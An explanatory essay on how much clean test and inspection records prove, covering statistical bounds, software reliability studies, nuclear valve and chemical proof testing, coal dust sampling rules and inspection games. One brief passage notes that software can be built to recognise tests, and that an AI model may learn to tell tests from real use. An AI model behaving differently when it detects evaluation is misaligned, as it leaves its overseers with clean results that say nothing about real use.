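A real hazard could have any rate, so a full analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before testing. Several priors are meant to express complete ignorance, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that they can lead to conflicting conclusions when the event has never occurred. After 300 clean tests, a prior that treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible gives an expected rate of about 0.33%. Another common choice gives about half that.

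The same paper warns against treating upper bounds as cautious estimates. Suppose a manager can fix only one of two equally harmful hazards. The first never appeared in 300 tests, so its upper bound is 1%. The second appeared in 150 of 30,000 tests, a rate of 0.5%. If the manager ranks them by their upper bounds, he will fix the first, although its true rate is probably lower. The paper recommends using all the available information in the prior instead.

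### One failure in a billion flights

Software can have a failure rate even though a program that gives the wrong answer to some input will always give the wrong answer to it, because events outside the program determine when that input arrives, and those events are random. In this sense, a software fault is a condition-dependent hazard.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test the software that keeps an aircraft in the air. They took a typical requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years. Butler and Finelli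 add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Even these figures understate the testing needed, because they give only the average wait for a single failure, and one failure is a poor basis for an estimate. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per 10 billion hours takes 30 billion hours without a failure, or about 342 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

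The requirement is strict because fleets are large. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the slightly looser standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

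Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether engineers could meet the aircraft requirement sooner by fixing each bug as it appears and projecting the improvement forward. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the experiment's six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

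Debugging yields smaller improvements over time because the most troublesome bugs tend to be found first. The remaining bugs cause errors less often, so removing one improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

### From a failure-free past to the next failure

Littlewood and Strigini put the question in a more practical way. If a program has run for T hours without failing, what is the chance that it will run for another t hours? With no evidence except the failure-free run, the chance that it will last another T hours is one half. They derive this as follows:

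1. Suppose the program fails at a constant but unknown average rate of r failures an hour. The chance that it survives T hours is then e^(−rT).
2. Before the test, treat every value of r as equally plausible. After T failure-free hours, the plausibility of each value is proportional to e^(−rT), so high rates have become much less plausible than low ones. The area under this curve is 1/T, so multiplying by T makes the total probability 1.
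3. For any given r, the chance of surviving a further t hours is e^(−rt). Averaging this over all values of r, weighted by their plausibility, means integrating e^(−rt) × T e^(−rT) from r = 0 to infinity. The answer is T/(T + t).
4. If t equals T, this is T/2T, or one half.

After 1,000 clean hours, the program therefore has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours, a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. It would have a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours only after a billion clean hours.

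The second step is the weak point. Littlewood and Strigini themselves call its prior "rather unrealistic", because a program that fails a million times an hour is initially as plausible under it as one that fails once a year. If the prior instead favoured low rates, with plausibility in inverse proportion to the square root of the failure rate, the one half would become 71%. But the program would still have only about a 0.1% chance of running for a billion hours without failure after 1,000 clean ones, so the choice of neutral prior matters much less than the shortage of evidence.

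With the original prior, there is also a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/T. The popular reading of the rule of three is therefore correct for someone who began with that prior, but not in general.

An engineer with good reasons to trust the program could start from a more favourable prior. Littlewood and Strigini ask how favourable that prior must be for him to conclude, after 1,000 clean hours, that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, he must give it a 45.8% chance before the test. The test raises this to 50%, so nearly all of his final confidence comes from his initial belief.

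Their argument allows for extremely reliable software. American telephone exchanges, which ran complex software, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They claim that before many copies had been in use for a long time, nobody could have known from testing that the exchanges would be this reliable.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question twenty years after submitting the paper, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They thought the earlier paper's basic message still held, and some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station was required to have a failure probability of no more than one in 10 million each time it was called upon. For a newer reactor design, the limit was one in a billion.

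Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more tests, which eased the shortage of evidence. But a simulation can leave out something important, and the program that checks the answers can accept a wrong one. As the number of tests grows, these doubts start to limit confidence more than the number of tests does. Littlewood and Strigini also said that how strong a claim testing can support depends on the system, the budget and the level of confidence required. They rejected a common reading of their first paper, that testing can never support a claim better than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

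### Clean results that are not independent

So far, each clean result has counted as a separate piece of evidence. But suppose an examiner takes a gas reading every minute for five hours one afternoon while the barometer is rising, and all 300 readings are clean. They are good evidence about that afternoon, but because they all come from the same weather, they are little better than one reading as evidence about the whole year.

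Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. It starts on 1 March 2016 and runs for 35,040 hours without failing, then fails on 29 February 2020. If each hour counted as an independent test, the rule of three would put the share of hours in which it fails below about 0.009%. If it fails for the whole of each 29 February, the true share is about 0.07%, eight times that bound. Counting days instead gives 1,460 clean results and a bound of about 0.2%, which the true share does fall below. All the hours in a day share the same date, so for this fault they amount to a single test. Even the daily count could not have predicted the failure, because dates come in a fixed order rather than at random.

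In another of their examples, a program adds one to a counter each time it runs. It works 65,535 times, then fails on the next run because the counter overflows. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each is different from running one copy for a million hours, because the short runs cannot reveal a fault that takes two hours to develop. Similarly, if the 10,000 copies in Butler and Finelli's calculation all have the same calendar fault, they will all run perfectly and then fail on the same day.

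Daniels and Tudor conclude that many statistical models of software reliability do not deserve confidence. Their examples show that the models' assumptions can fail badly, but not that they always fail. For example, an emergency shutdown system that returns to the same starting state before each test cannot build up a hidden count across tests. The case is harder when an engineer thinks the results are probably independent but is not sure.

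In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) model a system using how often it fails overall and how likely one failure is to follow another. If the two probabilities are equal, the results are independent. If the second is higher, failures and successes both come in clusters. In the extreme case, every result in a run is the same as the first. A system that fails on one demand in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests in a row. If its results were independent, it would pass 100,000 tests in a row only about once in 22,000 attempts.

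Salako and Zhao combine this model with conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, which few engineers can justify. The conservative method needs only beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. Many priors fit such a belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the tests.

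This simplified example uses invented figures. Suppose the requirement is at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Before testing, an engineer thinks there is a 75% chance that the system fails once in 100,000 demands, and a 25% chance that it fails slightly more often than the requirement allows. In the middle column of the table, all results are independent. In the right-hand column, the engineer assigns 5 of those 25 percentage points to the possibility that the system is inadequate and all its results are alike.

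| Clean tests | Confidence if results are independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With the doubt included, confidence rises at first because clean results make an inadequate system with independent results less likely. It later falls because even the good system would be very unlikely to pass a million tests, whereas an inadequate system whose results are all alike would almost certainly pass them. Results could all be alike if the tests were all easy, or if the program that checks the answers never reported a failure.

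Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall with smooth priors that allowed for any failure rate, however low, so confidence can fall even when the engineer is free to conclude, after a million clean tests, that the system is better than he had thought. The fall does not happen if he also believes that the system may have no faults, because a perfect system can pass any number of tests. If the 75% in the example were the probability he gave to the system being perfect, his confidence would rise to about 94% and stay there. It would never reach certainty, because clean results cannot distinguish a perfect system from an inadequate one that gives the same result every time.

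The difference can be very large. In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao consider a system that has passed 100,000 tests but is certain to have some fault. If the tests are independent, they can be 99% confident that the system fails on fewer than about one demand in 21,000. In an example that allows for correlation, the bound is one in ten. This is the worst case that the tests have failed to rule out, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate of how often the system fails. With fewer tests, or only slight doubts about independence, the usual calculation may be close to the conservative one.

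The companion paper also explains how a few failures can support more confidence than none. If one test fails and the next succeeds, this rules out the most troublesome explanation, that all the results must be alike. In the example above, with exactly one failure, the engineer's confidence would be only 48% after 10,000 tests but over 99.9% after 100,000. With no failures, it would be 85% in both cases. Confidence grows more slowly in the full model because it also allows for weaker correlations, but it can still approach certainty.

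In the companion paper, Salako and Zhao apply the model to self-driving cars, with a target of one fatal event in 100 million miles, roughly the average for American drivers. Each extra failure greatly increases the number of miles needed, and consecutive failures increase it further. If the engineer starts out believing too strongly that the results are correlated, then after a few isolated failures no number of clean miles can give him any guaranteed confidence.

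When engineers find a failure in a reactor's safety system, they repair the system and start the tests again. They can check that a test is able to detect failures without waiting for a real one, by planting a known fault and seeing whether the test detects it. A mine can check a methane detector in the same way, by exposing it to a known mixture of gas. A test that passes this check may still have been too easy.

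### What testing can still establish

Butler and Finelli's figures are huge because aircraft requirements are so strict. Many systems have much more modest targets, which take far less testing to demonstrate. Ladkin and Littlewood give the number of clean tests needed for a system that acts only on demand. The last column assumes that one test takes a minute.

| Highest acceptable failure probability | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Time for 95% confidence |
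|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 | 30 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3 weeks |

Ladkin and Littlewood add that these numbers hold only if the tests match future use exactly and detect every failure.

Designers can also build a system so that no single program needs to be extremely reliable. According to Littlewood and Strigini's first paper, British nuclear industry guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Salako and Zhao report that the main protection system at Sizewell B, which ran on software, had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, and a second, hardwired system had a target of one in 10,000. Multiplying the two targets gives the one in 10 million that the station needed, and testing can feasibly show whether each system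 meets its own target.

Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities is valid only if the systems fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which different teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs were difficult for all the teams. A software system and a hardwired one have less in common than two programs do, but an unusual emergency might still cause both to fail.

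Testing can also be practical for slow systems, because a tester can run through their inputs much faster than they arrive in real life. Butler and Finelli calculate the expected testing time before the first failure for a system with the same required failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours, assuming each test takes a tenth of a second. The time is 1.14 million years for a flight computer that receives ten inputs a second, about 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour, and 16 days if the inputs come once a month.

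They warn that the shorter times are optimistic. Slow systems usually do more work on each input, and someone has to check each answer. Computers are also much easier to speed up than physical processes. A laboratory can expose a methane detector to hundreds of gas mixtures in a day, but observing a mine through thirty winter storms requires waiting for the storms to happen.

Engineers know more about a system than its test results, including who designed it, how simple it is and whether similar systems have worked. Littlewood and Strigini accept all of this as evidence but find that it adds less than one might hope. If a design method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects and there was no other reason to trust it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), by the same kind of reasoning as before. After ten successes out of ten, this is 11/12, or about 92%, which leaves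 about an 8% chance that the new system falls short. The calculation also assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no reliable way to measure this similarity for software.

Evidence about design is more useful for showing that a system has no faults of a given kind than for estimating how often it fails. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini argued that good practice in writing and checking software supports claims that such faults are absent. This fits Salako and Zhao's result, because a long clean run can undermine confidence unless there is a well-founded belief that the system may be perfect. A short program that shuts down a reactor may be simple enough to justify that belief, but the software of a self-driving car is not.

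A mathematical proof can be the strongest evidence of this kind, but it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and covers only the conditions included in that description. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the proof may also contain a mistake, and they complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

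## Conditions the inspection never met

The rule of three assumes that tests sample real operating conditions at random, but few inspectors work that way. They tend to come on weekdays, in daylight, when the site is safe to enter and somebody is free to show them around. If a hazard appears only on stormy nights, they may never see it, however many times they visit.

### How often a visit meets the hazard

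Suppose that a hazard appears whenever some condition C holds, and at no other time. C holds for a fraction q of operating time. An inspector who arrives at a random moment has a chance q of meeting C, and if he does, he finds the hazard with probability s, the detection probability. Each visit therefore has a chance qs of finding the hazard. If the visits are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean, even though the hazard exists, is:

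(1 − qs)ⁿ

A condition that holds 1% of the time occurs for about 88 hours a year in a mine that never stops. If a hazard can be detected only under that condition, four visits in a year have a 96% chance of missing it, even with an instrument that always works. Someone who initially gave the hazard a 10% chance of existing would still give it 9.6% after those four clean visits. Reducing the chance of a clean record despite the hazard to below 5% takes 299 visits, or about 75 years at four visits a year.

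An instrument that detects the hazard only half the time requires about twice as many visits, but even 299 visits are far too many for most inspectorates. To do much better, inspectors have to change when they visit.

The formula also works for visits that are not random, if q becomes the share of visits that fall within C. For an inspector who never comes during C, that share is zero, so the chance of a clean record is 1 for any number of visits, and a 10% suspicion stays at 10% even after a thousand clean visits. If the inspector always comes during C, five clean visits cut a 10% suspicion to about 0.35%, even with the poorer instrument.

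| When the inspector comes | Share of visits during C | Detection probability | Clean visits for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never during C | 0% | Any | No number is enough |
| At random | 1% | 50% | 598 |
| At random | 1% | 100% | 299 |
| When a forecast predicts C, and is right half the time | 50% | 50% | 11 |
| Always during C | 100% | 50% | 5 |

Even a mediocre forecast of when the hazard will be present helps an inspector far more than a perfect instrument. In a gassy mine, a falling barometer could provide that forecast, but it helps less if it predicts storms better than it predicts gas. If gas escapes in only one storm out of three, and the inspector can't tell in advance which, only a third of his storm visits will happen while gas is escaping. He then needs 17 visits that find no gas, instead of five, for the same assurance.

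### Valves that nobody had tested under pressure

Nuclear power stations use electric motors to open and close many of their valves. Some of these valves are normally open, in pipes that carry steam or water out of the reactor's containment building, and must close if the pipe breaks downstream. The motor would then have to push the valve's disc shut while the steam or water rushing through pressed it sideways.

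American plants tested these valves under an American Society of Mechanical Engineers code. Staff opened and closed each valve and timed the movement, usually with no pressure or flow in the pipe. In June 1989, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told every plant that these tests were not enough. Its letter, *Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valve Testing and Surveillance*, better known as Generic Letter 89-10, dealt with whether the valves would work under "design-basis" conditions, meaning the normal operation, accidents and natural events that a plant's designers must allow for.

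A valve could pass the timing test and still fail in an accident because of its torque switch. This switch cuts off the motor when the turning force reaches a set limit, which protects the valve from damage. In an empty pipe, the disc slides easily and the valve closes fully before the force reaches the limit. A strong flow causes much more friction, and if staff have set the limit too low, the switch stops the motor while the valve is still partly open.

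Since 1985, the NRC had asked plants to check these settings in several systems. Serious pipe breaks are too rare for valve failures to be counted directly, so NRC staff extrapolated from the results of the checks. They concluded that valves would fail under design-basis conditions "much more often than had previously been estimated". The Idaho National Engineering Laboratory provided more direct evidence by testing full-size valves against the kind of flow a broken pipe would cause. Its early results indicated that some valves might face forces nobody had accounted for, and that the industry's equations for choosing motors might not leave enough margin. The laboratory also doubted that engineers could work out the right switch settings from tests at low or moderate pressure, whatever instruments they used.

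None of the ordinary timing tests were run under full flow, so they could not reveal a fault that appears only then. A valve could have passed hundreds of them without giving anyone a reason to think it would close against the flow from a broken pipe. The tests were good evidence about whether a motor had burnt out or a stem had jammed, since either fault would stop the valve in any conditions. The NRC therefore kept them, and wanted staff to open and close every valve without pressure, even where they could not test it with pressure.

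It asked each plant to work out the greatest pressure difference each valve would have to overcome, set the switches accordingly, and test the valve at that pressure or flow where practicable. Where such a test was not practicable, the plant had to explain why and say what it would do instead. It could use test results from similar valves or a prototype or, if there were none, rely on calculation until somebody produced them.

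The NRC did not ask plants to simulate a break in the pipe containing the valve, although their calculations had to allow for one. Evidence about the most severe condition therefore had to come largely from laboratory tests of valves. That evidence is useful, but how well it applies to a plant depends on how closely the laboratory valve resembles the plant's valve, which may be older, dirtier or differently adjusted.

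The letter also did not require a plant to repeat a valve's full-pressure test unless staff later replaced, modified or substantially overhauled the valve. This makes sense if friction inside the valve stays the same. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, most American operators agreed in 1996 to find out whether it did, in a joint five-year programme of tests at their own plants. The results apply only within that programme, because there were few data and the operators had analysed them differently. By then the NRC attributed the original problem to the code itself, which had concentrated on timing and leaks and gave too little weight to the conditions in which the valves had to work.

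### Proof tests in chemical plants

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives chemical plants similar advice. Many of their safety devices, such as a valve that shuts off the supply when a tank gets too full, are idle nearly all the time. Staff periodically run a proof test to find out whether the device has failed unnoticed.

HSE's *Control systems* advises plants to test a device under the conditions expected when it has to act. If that would be dangerous, they should state how they will find the failures that appear only under those conditions. They should also test the whole chain. A technician who feeds a false signal into the wiring can show that the alarm sounds and the valve closes, but will not discover that dirt has blocked the narrow pipe between the tank and the sensor.

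HSE distinguishes a proof test from moving a valve part of the way during normal operation. The partial movement may reveal that the valve has stuck but does not show that it can shut off the flow. The American timing test moved the valve all the way but had much the same weakness.

Plants often have good reasons for testing under easier conditions. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* mentions canisters of explosion-smothering powder, which staff cannot test without using them up. Other tests would expose workers to high pressure or toxic chemicals. But engineers usually calculate a safety device's reliability on the assumption that the proof test reveals every dangerous hidden failure. If the test misses some, the device is less reliable than they calculated.

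The chance of a fault that routine tests cannot find grows until a fuller test is done. Suppose a valve has a 2% chance each year of developing a dangerous hidden fault, and half of these faults show only under pressure. Staff test the valve without pressure every year and with pressure every four years. Just before the full test, there is about a 1% chance that the valve has a fault the annual test can find, because that test last ruled one out a year ago. The chance of a fault that shows only under pressure is about 4%, because staff last checked for one four years ago. An HSE example has the same pattern. By the end of four years, the untested part of the system accounts for most of the chance of failure, although every test on record may be clean.

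### Testing at the worst load

Where danger rises steadily with load, an inspector can test at the greatest load and skip the rest, because the chance of failure there is an upper limit for every smaller load. If a crane can safely lift twelve tonnes, nobody needs to check that it can lift three. This also solves the problem of rare conditions, since an engineer can test the crane at twelve tonnes today even if it may lift that much only once in ten years.

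The nuclear valves fit this pattern only in part. A plant could make a valve more likely to close against full pressure by raising the limit on its torque switch, but the motor would then also push harder when there was no pressure, and might damage the valve. A valve with a high setting might therefore close at full pressure but be damaged during a routine test in an empty pipe. The NRC warned plants to check for this.

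The worst case may also depend on a combination of conditions. An accident that breaks a pipe may reduce the voltage at the motor, so the hardest case for the valve combines full pressure with low voltage. The NRC accepted that plants might be unable to test valves in place at reduced voltage, and asked them to allow for low voltage in the switch settings. Ten factors that can each be high or low give 1,024 combinations, and the most dangerous one need not be the one with every factor high.

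The method often fails altogether for software. A program that divides by the difference between two sensor readings works when the readings are 10 and 90, or 49 and 51, but crashes when both are 50. A test at the highest possible readings would not reveal the fault unless the two readings happened to match. Littlewood and Strigini explain that digital systems do not respond smoothly to changes in their input, so an engineer cannot assume that a program which works at two values will also work between them. They attribute software failures to particular, unobvious combinations of events rather than to an excess of some identifiable stress.

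A load test is a good way to find faults that appear under heavy use, such as a program running out of memory when too many people use it. But passing the test does not rule out the fault in the division.

### Sampling real use

If no single test can represent all the others, testers can sample real use at random. Testers who pick the cases themselves may keep choosing ones they think are difficult, or ones they know the system can handle, whereas a random sample includes conditions that nobody suspects are important. Littlewood and Strigini report that some industrial teams have managed to match their tests to real use, and that the systems later performed as the teams had predicted.

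But random sampling relies on an accurate operational profile, and the profile depends on who uses the system and where. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. When they wrote, nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment was, so nobody could convert one site's failure rate into another's.

Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, try to deal with this for self-driving cars. They divide the inputs that a car's control software can receive into classes, and give each class i a share pᵢ of real driving. If the software has passed tᵢ tests in a class without failing, they estimate its chance of failure there as 1/(tᵢ + 2). This follows from the prior that treats every failure rate as equally plausible. The overall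 estimate weights each class by its share of driving:

chance of failure = p₁/(t₁ + 2) + p₂/(t₂ + 2) + …

Suppose a car moves from a city where sharp turns make up 1% of driving to one where they make up 20%. The manufacturer's 1,000 tests matched the first city's mix of driving, so only ten were sharp turns, and all were clean.

| Clean tests of ordinary driving | Clean tests of sharp turns | Estimate for the first city | Estimate for the second city |
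|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 10 | 0.18% | 1.75% |
| 1,090 | 10 | 0.17% | 1.74% |
| 990 | 110 | 0.11% | 0.26% |

The same car with the same test record has an estimated chance of failure nearly ten times as high in the second city. Another hundred tests of ordinary driving barely change that estimate, whereas a hundred tests of sharp turns cut it by a factor of nearly seven. The sharp-turn tests also help in the first city, where sharp turns are rare but account for almost half of the original estimate because so few tests covered them. So even a manufacturer that knows the profile exactly may do better to test rare conditions more often than they occur, and then weight the results by the profile.

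Haensel and colleagues propose collecting data from every car on the road, so that the profile adjusts quickly when the cars enter a new city. The manufacturer then recalculates the risk and adds tests where they reduce it most. It can either run enough tests to keep the risk below a fixed limit or allocate a fixed number of tests to reduce the risk as much as possible. The calculation also includes how likely an emergency is, such as a burst tyre, and how much harm would follow if the car handled it badly, which directs more tests towards rare but serious events.

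The method's reliability depends on how its classes are defined. Haensel and colleagues define them by the car's planned path and speed and its actual position, speed and orientation, so two journeys along the same street, one on a dry road and one on ice, could fall into the same class. A thousand clean tests on dry roads would then lower the estimate for icy roads too. The researchers also assume that an emergency is equally likely in every class, but tyres presumably burst more often at high speed. And since the profile of a new city comes from cars already driving there, the first journeys happen before the manufacturer knows how well its tests cover them.

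### Which shifts count

A similar problem arises in measuring the fine dust that American coal miners breathe, which causes black lung disease. This is a separate hazard from the explosive dust that settles on the floor. Cutting more coal generally puts more dust in the air, so a sample from a slow shift understates the mine's usual dust level. Mine operators take many of the official samples themselves and have an interest in low readings.

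The regulations therefore had to set how much coal a section must produce for a sample to count. Until 2014, production had to be at least 50% of the average during the operator's last sampling period, so the minimum could fall from one period to the next. If a section normally produced 1,000 tonnes a shift, the operator could sample it at 500 tonnes. The average for that period would then be 500 tonnes, so 250 would be enough the next time.

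MSHA's *Lowering Miners' Exposure to Respirable Coal Mine Dust* (2014) raised the minimum production for a sampled shift to 80% of the average over the last 30 production shifts, sampled or not. MSHA was concerned that operators could otherwise sample at times that made miners' exposure look too low. It also expected miners to do their usual jobs in their usual places during sampling, and to cut the coal in the usual sequence.

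Even tests at 80% of average production can understate the dust on a typical shift. Suppose dust rises in proportion to production, and an average shift has 1.8 milligrams per cubic metre of air. A shift at 80% would have 1.44, just below the limit of 1.5 that came into force in 2016. An operator who tested only on such shifts could pass every time, even though the typical shift was over the limit.

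The 2014 rule closed two other gaps. Operators had sampled for at most eight hours, so nobody measured the dust a worker breathed during the other four hours of a twelve-hour shift. The rule required them to sample the whole shift. Operators had also been required to act only if the average of five samples was too high. Four shifts at 1.2 milligrams and one at 4.0 average 1.76, which was below the old limit of 2.0, so the operator would not have had to act on the bad shift. Under the new rule, operators must act on a single sample if it is high enough to show with 95% confidence that the shift exceeded the limit.

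A commenter argued that the draft rule did not need to define a normal shift, because a sampler worn by each miner would measure what that miner actually breathed at any level of production. But the sampler measures only the shifts on which the miner wears it. If he wears it only on slow days, the readings will be accurate for those days but will not show how much dust he breathes on busy ones.

Wearing a dust monitor every day would solve this, and MSHA originally proposed something close to it. From February 2016, operators had to use continuous personal dust monitors for the underground miners with the dustiest jobs. These devices show the dust level during the shift, while results from the older samplers often took a week or more to arrive. The draft rule would have required operators to sample those jobs seven days a week, all year, but MSHA dropped this requirement from the final version.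 According to MSHA's *2014 Final Dust Rule*, a summary of the new requirements, operators must sample the job with the most dust on 15 consecutive normal production shifts each quarter.

That makes 60 shifts a year. A section that cuts coal on two shifts a day, 250 days a year, has 500 production shifts, so the monitor covers every minute of about 12% of them. Taking 15 shifts in a row makes it harder for an operator to pick out the quiet ones, but all 15 may fall within the same stretch of coal, and a dustier stretch may come the following month.

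Black lung develops over years of breathing dust, so the usual dust level matters most, and it makes sense to sample normal shifts. Methane, however, can kill during a single hour of high concentration. A mine that sampled methane only on representative days would learn its typical level but might miss a dangerous rise.

### Conditions that nobody has listed

Targeting inspections at dangerous conditions is efficient, but inspectors can target only conditions somebody has thought of. They can also forget a condition their predecessors knew about, as when MSHA's warnings about gas from the floor of the Upper Big Branch mine went missing from the files.

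Keeping some visits random helps find hazards that depend on conditions nobody has listed, but mainly when those conditions are common. Suppose an inspector with a perfect instrument makes 40 visits to a mine, five when the barometer is falling and 35 at random. If the mine has a second hazard that depends on an unknown condition, and that condition holds 10% of the time, the chance that all 35 random visits miss it is about 2.5%. That chance rises to about 70% if the condition holds 1% of the time, and to about 97% if it holds one hour in a thousand.

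A realistic test can find some of the rare conditions. Nuclear engineers had always known that a pipe might break, but they had not fully worked out how the escaping steam or water would act on a valve. The Idaho laboratory did not need a complete list of these forces, because testing a full-size valve in a full-strength flow would expose it to them whether or not anyone had predicted them. A calculation, or a test that applies the expected forces one by one, includes only the forces the engineer has thought of. This is a strong reason to reproduce the real event as closely as safety allows, even when a simpler test seems to cover all the expected forces.

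Inspectors can also look for gaps in their coverage without knowing which conditions are dangerous. If a mine records air pressure every hour, its manager can compare the fastest fall during any inspection with the fastest fall during the year. If those were 200 and 900 pascals an hour, nobody inspected the mine when pressure was falling fastest, and the manager knows what kind of day to choose for the next inspection. The same comparison works for temperature, production or airflow, but only for conditions that somebody has recorded. At Coxlodge, even a perfect barometer log would not have shown which ventilation doors were open.

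## Inspections that change what they inspect

An inspector who chose stormy days, busy shifts and times of full pressure could see a plant under nearly every condition in its records. But an inspection would be under way during all his visits and almost never at other times, and some hazards depend on that difference. If a pit manager sends extra air round the workings only for the inspector's visit, the readings are correct, but they don't represent the air the miners breathe for the rest of the week.

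In the earlier formula for repeated visits, the condition C would now be "nobody is inspecting". C may hold 99% of the time, which makes the hazard common. But if the manager always prepares before a visit, no inspection takes place while C holds, so clean visits are no evidence against the hazard.

An inspection can change what it inspects in three ways. People may hear of a visit and prepare for it. Engineers may write software that recognises a test and changes what the machine does. An AI model may learn during training to tell tests from real use, although nobody programmed it to. An inspectorate can try to keep its visits secret, but this does not help against software or an AI model, because the clues are in the test itself.

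### People who prepare for a visit

A simple model called an inspection game shows how much it matters when people are warned of a visit, as the foremen were at Upper Big Branch. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed an early version in 1962, in which inspectors check compliance with arms control agreements.

Each day, the operator of a mine decides whether to follow a safety rule. If he breaks it and nobody catches him, he gains g. If an inspector catches him, he loses f, counting the fine, the lost production and the gain he has to give up. If he follows the rule, he gains and loses nothing. When the chance of an inspection on any day is p, the average result of breaking the rule is:

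(1 − p)g − pf

This is zero or less, so that breaking the rule does not pay, when:

p ≥ g/(g + f)

Suppose skipping the work saves an operator $2,000 a day and being caught costs him $18,000. The threshold is 2,000/20,000, or 10%, so inspecting on one working day in ten, chosen at random, is just enough to deter him. If inspectors miss half of the violations present when they visit, they have to come on one working day in five.

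This works only if the operator cannot predict which days inspectors will come. If he always gets a warning, he follows the rule only on inspection days and is never caught. Partial warning also removes much of the deterrent. Suppose inspectors come on 10% of days and he learns of 90% of their visits in advance. On a day without a warning, the chance of an inspection is only about 1.1%, and deterring him would take a loss of $180,000.

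| Share of visits the operator hears about | Chance of a visit on a day without a warning | Loss needed to deter him |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $18,000 |
| 50% | 5.3% | $36,000 |
| 90% | 1.1% | $180,000 |
| All | 0% | No loss is enough |

The inspectorate could instead keep the loss at $18,000 and visit more often, but with 90% of visits leaked it would have to visit on about 53% of days, which would cost far more than keeping the visits secret.

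An operator can also use the timetable to predict inspections. If inspectors make exactly six visits in a quarter of 60 working days, the operator knows after the sixth that no more will come until the next quarter. An inspectorate can avoid this by drawing lots each morning with a one-in-ten chance of a visit, which still averages six visits a quarter. But some quarters would then have three visits and others nine, which is awkward for an agency with a fixed staff and a legal minimum to meet.

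The cost of inspections also affects how often operators break the rule. Suppose a visit costs the inspectorate $1,000 and catching a violation is worth $20,000 to it. If the operator always complied, the inspectorate would stop visiting to save money, and the operator would then start breaking the rule. The only stable outcome is for the operator to break the rule on 5% of days, which makes a visit just worth its cost, and for the inspectorate to visit on 10% of days. A higher fine would then reduce the number of visits without changing the number of violations. The inspectorate can avoid this outcome by committing in advance to visit on slightly more than 10% of days, whatever it finds. This is one argument for setting minimum inspection frequencies by law, as the American Mine Act does.

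Real operators are less calculating than this. Many follow safety rules because they don't want to hurt anybody, and few know how likely an inspection is. But the model still shows why leaks also weaken the evidence from a clean visit. Suppose an operator breaks the rule whenever he has no warning of a visit, and the inspector never misses a violation. If the operator has warning of 10% of visits, one clean result cuts the odds that he is a habitual violator by a factor of ten. If he has warning of 90%, the same reduction takes 22 clean visits.

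### Improvements that outlast the visit

Inspections sometimes cause the changes inspectors hope for. California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selects some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used this as a natural experiment, comparing 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

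The random choice matters because inspectors usually go where there has just been an accident or a complaint. A workplace that has had an unusually bad year tends to have a better one next, whether or not anybody inspects it, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit inspections with improvement that was due to chance.

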